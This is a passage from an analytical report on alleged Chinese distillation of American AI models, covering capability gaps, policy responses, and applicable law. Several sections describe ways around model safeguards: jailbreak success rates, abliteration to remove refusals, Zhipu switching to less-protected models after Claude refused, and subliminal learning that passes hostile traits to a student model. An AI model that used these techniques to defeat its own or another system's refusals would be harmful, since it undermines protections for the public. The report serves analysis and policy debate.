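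Their claims about Moonshot have similar problems. The models they say it distilled include gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, and GPT-3, a 2020 model whose outputs would be of little use in training a modern one. The agencies also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is enough time to collect answers and add them to a late stage of fine-tuning, but not to build most of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

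These errors weaken the agencies' conclusion that distillation is the core of the companies' work, though they don't show that the companies are innocent. The agencies say they drew that conclusion from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, not of how much the data improved their models.

### Was $5.6 million a misleading figure?

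The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because they say it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. DeepSeek calculated the figure by pricing the 2.8 million chip-hours of V3's training at $2 each, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure is therefore not the full cost of developing V3, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

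Adding the price of distilled data would barely change the $5.6 million figure. R1's fine-tuning set of about 6.4 billion tokens would have cost $64,000 at $10 per million tokens, or roughly 1% of that figure. The agencies may instead mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce data of the same quality without an American model. That could be much more, but they don't estimate it.

DeepSeek denies intentionally including text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of V3's pretraining. That denial doesn't cover fine-tuning, where copied answers would have been most useful.

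### The gap between open and closed models

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka (2026) calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the first day a closed model reached the same score on an index of many tests. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

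These numbers depend on when they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI, a research group, finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. In its longer comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. American labs may also have stronger unreleased models, and Lambert thinks Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes their models look a little closer than they are.

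The gap between Chinese and American models doesn't by itself show distillation, though some people treat it as evidence. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind so consistently because each one follows a cycle of copying and release. Copying would produce that pattern, but so would reading American papers, hiring experienced researchers, or learning from a released product that something is possible. The lag also hasn't been very steady, ranging from four to 14 months since 2023 by Epoch AI's count.

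A short lag behind the leading closed models isn't a reliable sign of secret distillation. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, compared with 130 days for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3 at their releases, and Meta's lag can be explained without secret distillation. Amazon's Ergo trails the best Chinese model by about three months, even though Amazon has far better access to chips. Distillation could explain that gap, but so could differences in what the companies chose to work on.

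The timing of K3 also casts doubt on Fable 5's role in it. K3 came out in July with a lag of 95 days, so it matched a score that a closed model had reached by April. Moonshot didn't need to distill Fable 5, which came out in June, to reach that score.

Comparing scores across subjects doesn't show how much capability spreads through distillation either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Coding and science skills may be easier to copy, or Chinese companies may have concentrated on them because they are worth more to customers, and the scores fit both explanations.

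What matters for policy is the difference between two gaps:

$$\text{effect of distillation} = G_{\text{without}} - G_{\text{with}}$$

Here $G_{\text{with}}$ is the observed gap and $G_{\text{without}}$ is the gap there would have been if nobody had distilled. The best Chinese model is 93 days behind. If it would have been 100 days behind without distillation, then distillation narrowed the gap by a week; if 273 days, by six months. The observed gap is equally consistent with both.

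It is even harder to say what percentage of Chinese progress comes from distillation, because distillation and reinforcement learning strengthen each other. Suppose a model scores 20 on a test with neither, 45 with distillation alone, 40 with reinforcement learning alone and 75 with both. Distillation adds 25 points without reinforcement learning and 35 with it, so 45% and 64% are equally valid figures for its share of the total 55-point gain.

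### What experiment would settle it?

In the ideal experiment CNAS describes, a researcher would train a Chinese lab's model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. But outsiders have neither the lab's training data nor the distilled data, and runs of this size cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A smaller experiment could skip pretraining, the most expensive part to repeat, because many Chinese labs publish their models. A research group could take an open base model from before the campaigns, train several copies on different data, and then put them all through the same reinforcement learning. One copy would learn from a closed model's answers, with the provider's permission. The others would learn from human experts' answers, an open model's answers, or their own best attempts. These alternatives matter because a lab that lost access to Claude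 would train on something else. If the copy that learned from experts did almost as well as the first, distillation would mainly save money and time.

The group would have to continue the reinforcement learning long enough to see whether an early advantage disappears. It would also have to test the models on coding and other long tasks as well as mathematics, using new questions that none of the models could have seen. The result would apply to that base model and teacher, and might not hold for a model ten times larger, but it would be better evidence than anything now public.

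Anthropic's new defences may provide a cruder test. If they have cut the reasoning that copiers extract by 90 to 99%, and if Chinese labs depend on that reasoning, those labs' models should start to fall further behind during 2027. But on 16 November, five weeks after Anthropic reported its results, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused a wider gap. If the gap doesn't widen, the result will be easier to interpret, though copiers may by then have switched to summaries, purchased transcripts or another company's models.

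## Do safeguards carry over to the copied model?

Anthropic gives safety as a main reason for fighting unauthorised distillation. It argues that a student model doesn't inherit its teacher's refusals, does gain dangerous skills, and ends up more dangerous than the model its developer would have released anyway. There are good reasons to believe the claim about refusals. The evidence on dangerous skills is thinner, and nobody has made the comparison that would settle the third claim.

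### Why students see few refusals

A student model learns only from the text it is trained to reproduce, and copiers mostly collect code, solved problems and reasoning. Claude has no reason to refuse a question about the price of pens, so its answer can't teach the student when to refuse. If Claude does refuse a question, the copier's script discards the refusal because it doesn't match the known answer.

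Other safeguards are not contained in the model's answers. Anthropic's classifiers are separate programs that check traffic to and from Claude, so a student model trained on a million of Claude's answers does not get a copy of the classifiers.

Distillation can transfer a model's caution if the copier chooses to collect examples of it. DeepSeek allegedly did this with Claude's answers to politically sensitive questions, and it could have collected refusals to help with weapons in the same way. Copied models lose refusals because copiers don't select them as training data.

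Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were unlikely to retain safeguards, and in September, more categorically, that safeguards "do not transfer". It didn't present a test with either statement. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says only that safeguards don't necessarily transfer. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because the student model may already have been trained to refuse some requests before it sees any of the teacher's text. The article adds that distillation can erode that training.

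### Subliminal learning

A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student on the lists. After training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but the student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions.

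The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, because it depends on the two models starting from the same parameters. Coding answers from Claude would therefore probably not pass its caution, or some hidden fault, to a Chinese model in this way.

Suppose a small change $\Delta$ to those parameters gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to a small change in each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply that direction by $\Delta$:

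$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the student started from different parameters, $\Delta$ has no corresponding meaning in its network, so the argument no longer applies.

Claude and Qwen come from different companies and don't share a starting point, so subliminal learning probably transfers neither good nor bad traits between them. It matters more when a company distils one version of its own model into another.

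### How Chinese models respond to harmful requests

The largest published difference comes from tests reported in September 2025 by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When prompted with a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals), DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

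Results from Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected, show a less tidy division between the two countries. The maximum score is 1, and higher scores mean safer answers:

| Model | Developer | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0.99 | 0.66 |
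| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 0.92 | 0.40 |

All six models did well on SimpleSafetyTests. On HarmBench, which is harder, R1 scored about half as high as GPT-5 but higher than Grok-4, an American model.

Newer Chinese models refuse more, at least when the request is openly malicious. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Zhipu model refused most of 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

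The exploit tasks had no openly malicious framing, and a security team might make the same request to test its own software. This may explain why the nonprofit SaferAI got a worse result. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks that have both harmful and legitimate uses.

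A model that refuses direct harmful requests may still have little resistance to adversarial prompts. In *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request, but adversarial prompts succeeded at least 98% of the time.

CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models also combines the effects of training and filters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as anyone who downloads the model might, and tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on. This fairly compares what a malicious user would face, but it exaggerates any difference in how readily the models themselves refuse.

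None of these tests isolates the effect of distillation. The US agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Zhipu of distillation, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 had. A developer's own safety training evidently makes a large difference. The smaller experiment outlined in the previous section could measure how distillation affects safeguards if the researchers also counted refusals.

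### Do dangerous skills transfer?

In September Anthropic reported that its own research had found that a distilled model could help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. Anthropic explains that general reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task, so someone who copies a model's reasoning about ordinary code also gets some help with hacking.

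Anthropic hasn't published the experiment described in that report. The report doesn't identify the teacher or the student, describe the tests, give the size of the gains, or indicate whether the student improved more than it would have with reasoning from an open model. If the student was closely related to the teacher, subliminal learning could have contributed, and the result might not apply to a Chinese model trained on Claude's text.

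The claim is more plausible for cybersecurity than for biology, because finding a flaw in a program is close to ordinary debugging. Biology depends more on facts, which a model mostly learns in pretraining, although better reasoning may help it use them. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained in 2023 showed little of this spillover, but they weren't trained on long reasoning traces.

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about three months behind the best closed models overall, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind them in cyber. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) This suggests that hacking skill doesn't come automatically with general ability. The evaluators gave each model 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was being able to run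 any code the attacker chooses, which the most capable models achieved on an average of 20 flaws and K3 achieved on none.

K3 did better in a simulated break-in to a company network with no active defenders. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

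The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. If the teacher model refuses to write the hardest exploits, copiers could be left without examples of them to train on. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking than into coding, which more customers pay for.

### Zhipu's cyber campaign

Anthropic says that before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, it tried to collect cyber skills from Claude Fable rather than relying on them to arrive as a by-product. When Fable's safeguards foiled the attempt, Zhipu turned to two models it judged less protected, using one to solve its hacking exercises and the other to grade the solutions. This is good evidence that a teacher model's refusals can prevent copiers from extracting a particular skill. It also shows that refusals achieve little when a comparable model will answer.

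AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an open model. Researchers at Epoch AI found that the model could turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

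We can't tell how much of this came from the American models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu also had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Copied solutions could have given the model its first successes in that practice, as they did for mathematics in the Oxford experiments. Anthropic hasn't said how many of Zhipu's 3.4 million exchanges concerned cyber skills.

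### Would the model be safer without distillation?

Even if Claude's refusals transferred perfectly, they might not last. Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing, or use a technique called abliteration to find and remove the pattern inside the model that produces refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The same applies to open models from Meta or OpenAI, whether or not their developers distilled anything.

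Refusals still matter for people who use a model through its developer's app or API, because these users can't alter the model. They probably include most casual users, since running a near-frontier model privately takes expensive hardware. But a developer can add its own safeguards to a model it hosts, so it doesn't need to inherit any from the model it copied.

Zhipu says it added safeguards to GLM-5.3. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Zhipu also delayed releasing the parameters for two weeks to strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access first. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

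GLM-5.3's safeguards appear to be weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Their result shows that Zhipu released a powerful model with poor protection, but it doesn't show that distillation caused the poor protection. An American lab can also release a model that refuses too little, as Grok-4's HarmBench score shows.

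Strong safeguards don't eliminate misuse. Anthropic's September report describes how a Russian espionage group and criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective used Claude in real attacks. Anthropic could ban those accounts and study their activity, but Zhipu can't do either when someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private server.

Distillation can change when such a model arrives. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 the best open model. Epoch's average gap for general ability is only four months, which is further evidence that cyber skills don't simply follow from general ability. If Epoch counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the best closed models of January or February. Anthropic didn't announce Claude Mythos Preview until April, so Fasano and colleagues'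 comparison of the two models shouldn't be taken to mean that they are equally good. Both can build complete exploits without human help, but they may differ greatly in how often they succeed.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders, Mythos Preview helped find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for two models released in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Its tests differ from Epoch's, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show whether the gap has changed since the summer.

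Distillation makes matters worse to the extent that it shortens this preparation time. If GLM-5.3 would have been nine months behind without American models' answers, defenders lost two or three months to Zhipu's campaign. They lost almost no time if Zhipu could have reached the same level just as quickly through its own practice tasks.

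## How have governments responded?

Since April 2026, the US government has repeatedly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, but it has relied mainly on warnings. By mid-October, it had not put any company on its trade blacklist for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Its toughest step, a November rule on chips, would apply to Chinese developers even if they had never copied an American model. China's government rejects the accusations and threatens to retaliate against sanctions. The US government has difficulty responding partly because it is unclear whether distillation is illegal, even when it clearly breaks a lab's contract.

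### April: a committee report and a White House memo

In April 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on how China obtains American AI technology. Most of it concerns chips and chipmaking equipment, but one of its eight findings is about distillation. The committee examined the software and wholesalers behind the proxy services. It found that two free programs for forwarding requests, One API and New API, had been copied and modified about 11,000 times on the code-sharing site GitHub. One reseller, CloseAI, whose customers include Alibaba, Tencent and Peking University, advertises "model distillation training" as a use for its service. Another, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of usage a day.

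The committee also claims that every prompt sent this way is accessible to organisations that answer to the Chinese state, because the traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. This is probably an overstatement, since encryption normally hides the text from the telecoms company that carries it. But the reseller can read the text, and the committee notes that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with intelligence work.

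The report recommends treating distillation as industrial espionage. The committee wants the State Department to refer suitable cases to prosecutors, and the Commerce Department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to export controlled technology to anyone on that list, and the committee wants officials to refuse such licences by default. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, well before the campaign that Anthropic says Zhipu ran in June and July 2026.

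On 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum known as NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). It makes four commitments:

- The government will tell American AI companies what it knows about distillation campaigns, including the methods and who is involved.
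- It will help companies coordinate their defences.
- It will work with them on best practices for detecting and stopping distillation.
- It will "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

The first three items on the memo's list offer help to American companies, and only the fourth concerns the copiers. Uren found the list underwhelming and compared it to the ineffective measures Washington had used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He was most disappointed that the memo didn't mention chip export controls, which he considers the government's best tool. The administration had loosened those controls in January, when it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Uren suspected that the White House didn't want a fight over chips just before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

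Antitrust law complicates the promise to help companies coordinate, because it limits what competitors such as the labs may share. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty about these limits was holding back information sharing on distillation. The article argues that courts would probably allow labs to share narrow technical details, such as the signs of a fake account network, but that cautious company lawyers will slow such sharing until the government issues guidance. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the antitrust agencies reassured companies in 2014 and Congress followed with a law in 2015. The author's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has formally asked for similar guidance on AI.

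The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent a formal protest to Beijing. But distillation seems to have played little part in Trump's visit. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Trump's comments afterwards suggested little discussion of AI beyond shared safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls.

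### What would H.R. 8283 do?

Congress has a more forceful proposal, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, introduced it on 15 April 2026. The details here come from the bill as introduced, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee later amended.

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The copier must also do at least one of three things:

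1. get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
2. use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
3. violate terms of service that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs.

The third condition makes the definition broad enough to cover even the European start-up from the first section, which trained a chatbot on Claude's answers without hiding who it was. The start-up would also become an "entity of concern", a label that covers anyone in China or Russia and any other foreigner who carries out such an attack. An American start-up that did the same thing would not get the label.

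The bill defines resellers just as broadly. A "fraudulent account network provider" is any foreign business that knowingly supplies accounts to people or companies in China that location rules would otherwise block from using the model. A transfer station that served only students and programmers would qualify, even if none of them had ever trained a model. The bill exempts services that disguise a user's location to protect free expression.

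Officials could infer that someone was distilling from the volume and timing of requests, their focus on particular skills, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Labs look for the same patterns, which often have innocent explanations. A mistake by a lab usually costs someone an account, but under H.R. 8283 it could contribute to much heavier penalties:

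1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department and other agencies would have to identify attackers and account sellers.
2. The State Department would publish the attackers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years.
3. A committee of agencies would vote on whether to add companies, and affiliates in which they own at least half, to the Entity List.
4. The President could freeze their property in the United States and ban transactions with them.

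The vote in the third step would apply only to attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns disclosed so far would not trigger it. The President could still freeze the property of the companies behind those campaigns.

Just Security approves of the sanctions being optional, because a president can then postpone them, or offer to drop them if a lab closes its fake accounts and makes commitments that outsiders can verify. But a president may also do nothing, for reasons unrelated to distillation. The article acknowledges industry's worries about the burden on American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models would face difficult questions if the government sanctioned the developers.

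Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to basing sanctions on terms of service. These are private contracts that companies often change, and they prohibit much conduct that poses little or no security risk. She would limit sanctions to cases involving both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which would exclude the European start-up. She also wants explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development.

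Maldonado is also concerned about the evidence behind the public list, which she expects to depend largely on what AI companies report. She wants the government to publish a summary of its reasons for each name. Just Security is more hopeful that official assessments would improve a debate based so far on the labs' own disclosures. That depends on how carefully the agencies check what the labs tell them. The errors in the agencies' September advisory suggest that a published summary would help outsiders catch similar mistakes.

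The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. In June, Huizenga proposed adding it to a larger bill, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The Lobby's legislative tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), lists votes in the full House and the Senate as pending. Cost is unlikely to stop the bill, since CBO (2026), Congress's budget office, estimates that sharing information and writing the required reports would take five full-time staff and cost $35 million through 2031.

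A second, more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the government's standards agency, NIST, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides introduced it in October. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers of open models. Harrigan told Johnson that China may prefer to stay six to 12 months behind, copy American models for 5 to 10% of the cost, and overtake the United States if American investment falters. Copying alone wouldn't be enough for China to overtake the United States.

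### Controls, threats and talks from June to September

In June the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted them. Uren thinks the controls would probably have prevented Chinese distillation of these models, but only because they effectively prevented everyone from using them. He doesn't say the government imposed them to stop distillation, so they are weak evidence of how far it would go to do that. The controls also didn't stop copiers from using older Claude models.

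Reuters reported in mid-June that US officials planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. According to Uren, they held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. He concluded that the overall trade relationship is an obstacle to action against particular labs, though he considers such action more promising than trying to shut down the grey market. Anthropic had urged Congress to penalise the labs, and pointed out that Alibaba has operations in the United States and is listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

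American officials warned Chinese regulators at the July meetings in Chengdu that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters (via AsiaOne). The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, it also said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. That is more conciliatory than anything China has said in public, though only the American side has described the offer. The offer would also mean little unless the two governments agreed on what counts as theft.

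Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July brought the dispute back into public view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when covert, industrial-scale distillation becomes theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Michael Kratsios, who had signed the April memo, praised legitimate distillation for producing smaller and more efficient models, and condemned only the large-scale, covert kind. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* interprets these statements as a way to act against particular Chinese companies without restricting the open-weight models that many American businesses use. That is hard to do with Moonshot, which is one of the accused companies and also the developer of a popular open-weight model.

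The security agencies' advisory of 8 September carried no penalties. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### November's chip restrictions

The government took stronger action in November, but it targeted Chinese companies' use of chips rather than distillation. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November uses licence requirements to restrict these companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Existing controls had mostly governed where chips could be shipped, so a Chinese company could still rent a restricted chip in Malaysia and use it over the internet.

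The House China committee had asked for a rule like this in April. It cited reports that Alibaba was training its Qwen models in Southeast Asia, and that ByteDance was using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through another company. The new rule affects distillation indirectly, because those who copy a model still need chips to train on the outputs they collect.

Chinese labs appear to be taking the restrictions seriously. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Zhipu's next flagship model was already late, partly because of American labs' defences against distillation, according to one person familiar with the matter.

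The rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Bessent announced the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but the agreement doesn't address distillation. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test the two countries' improved relations.

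### China's position

China's Ministry of Commerce has given the fullest official replies. On 27 July, after Bessent's warning, it said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called the American approach "AI hegemony". China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that the ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as leading American ones and that some led the world in certain fields. Similar release dates don't rule out distillation, because a lab can collect answers from one version of Claude and release its own model at about the same time as the next version.

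The ministry answered the September advisory within a day. According to Chen and Li in the state-run Global Times, it called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It promised resolute countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but didn't specify them.

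The ministry is right about the technique, as Kratsios and the US agencies acknowledge, but it again didn't address the fake accounts. Chen and Li object that the advisory provided no evidence. That is a reason to doubt the accusations, but it doesn't show that they are groundless.

China's domestic policy openly encourages distillation. The January policy package for manufacturers calls for small models for specific industrial uses, which a factory can get by distilling a large Chinese model. This gives Beijing a reason to resist any international rule that treats the technique itself as suspect.

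### Other governments

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom appears to have taken a public position on distillation. When Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, they didn't examine where the model's skills came from. Some British officials seem more worried about American restrictions than about distillation. Chen and Li cite a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give the British institute its latest model for testing before release. According to the report, this had raised fears within the British government that American companies were going along with their own government's protectionism.

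The US government would benefit from other countries' help, because copiers can send requests through almost any country. Maldonado suggests that the United States agree on common norms with Britain, Japan, Canada and France. Those governments might find it easier to support a rule against account fraud than one that enforces American companies' terms of service.

### Which laws might distillation break?

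No law prohibits distillation as such, so the legality of a campaign depends on how the copier obtained the outputs and what it took. Breach of contract is the clearest claim. Anyone who opens an account with Anthropic or OpenAI accepts their limits on training competing models. The lab would have to show that the copier agreed to the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused the lab a loss. It wouldn't have to prove that the outputs were secret or that it owned them, the points on which most other claims are weak.

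But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a reseller opened the account with the help of someone recruited in Latin America, the Chinese lab that sent the prompts may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic would then have to prove that the reseller was acting for the lab. SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, may have made no promise to Anthropic at all. Damages are also hard to calculate, since many copiers paid for their tokens and Anthropic would have to show that it lost business to the model trained on its outputs. Even if Anthropic won, it could struggle to collect money from a company whose assets are in China. Alibaba, which has American operations, would be easier to collect from than DeepSeek.

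Copyright law is poorly suited to stopping distillation. It protects expression, such as the text of a program, but not the ability to write programs, which is what the copier wants. A copier does reproduce Claude's answers when it saves them as training data, but Anthropic would have trouble suing over them because its terms give customers ownership of their outputs. American copyright law also requires a human author, so an answer written entirely by a machine may have no copyright owner.

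Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An answer that Claude gives to any paying customer would be hard to defend as a secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it, and a copier could argue that it did this. Labs have a better case for hidden reasoning, because they work hard to protect it. The act also counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and using a false identity could qualify. The defences that labs built to make copying harder may therefore also help them in court.

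The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits using a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that someone who is allowed to see information doesn't break this law merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. An engineer who opens a genuine account and trains a competing model on the answers therefore probably commits no computer crime. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against someone who returned under a false name after a ban, or who tricked a model into revealing reasoning that no customer is allowed to see. They could also bring ordinary fraud charges against people who pay with stolen cards, but those people might be account sellers who know nothing about distillation.

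Economic espionage is the hardest claim to prove. It requires a stolen trade secret, so all the problems described above apply, and prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The US agencies' inference that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns is far from enough to show this. The House China committee cites the January 2026 conviction of a former Google engineer, the first for economic espionage related to AI. He had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's computing systems while secretly working as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. Prosecutors in that case had a defendant they could arrest and documents that Google had never offered to customers, but they might have neither in a distillation case.

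Some of the strongest supporters of punishment recognise these gaps. Maldonado thinks computer-fraud and trade-secret law are probably not enough to deal with large, state-affiliated campaigns. The House committee titled part of its report "What China Must Steal", but explained that it used "steal" in a broad strategic sense and that existing law doesn't always clearly cover the conduct. Bessent's warning applied only to distillation that amounts to theft.

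Sanctions avoid most of these problems because the government doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. To add a company to the Entity List, officials need reasonable cause to believe that its activities threaten American national security or foreign policy interests. Sanctions are therefore quicker than a trial, but nobody has to test the labs' evidence in open court. H.R. 8283 would go further by making breach of a private contract, the one claim that is fairly easy to establish, a possible basis for freezing a company's property.

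### Do American labs apply a double standard?

China's Commerce Ministry makes its own version of this charge, saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also says that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Both claims could be true without showing a double standard, because many Chinese developers publish their models under licences that let others build on them. An American start-up can distil one of these models without using fake accounts or breaking a contract. The charge would be stronger if an American lab had secretly distilled a closed Chinese model against its developer's terms, but the ministry's statements don't identify such a case.

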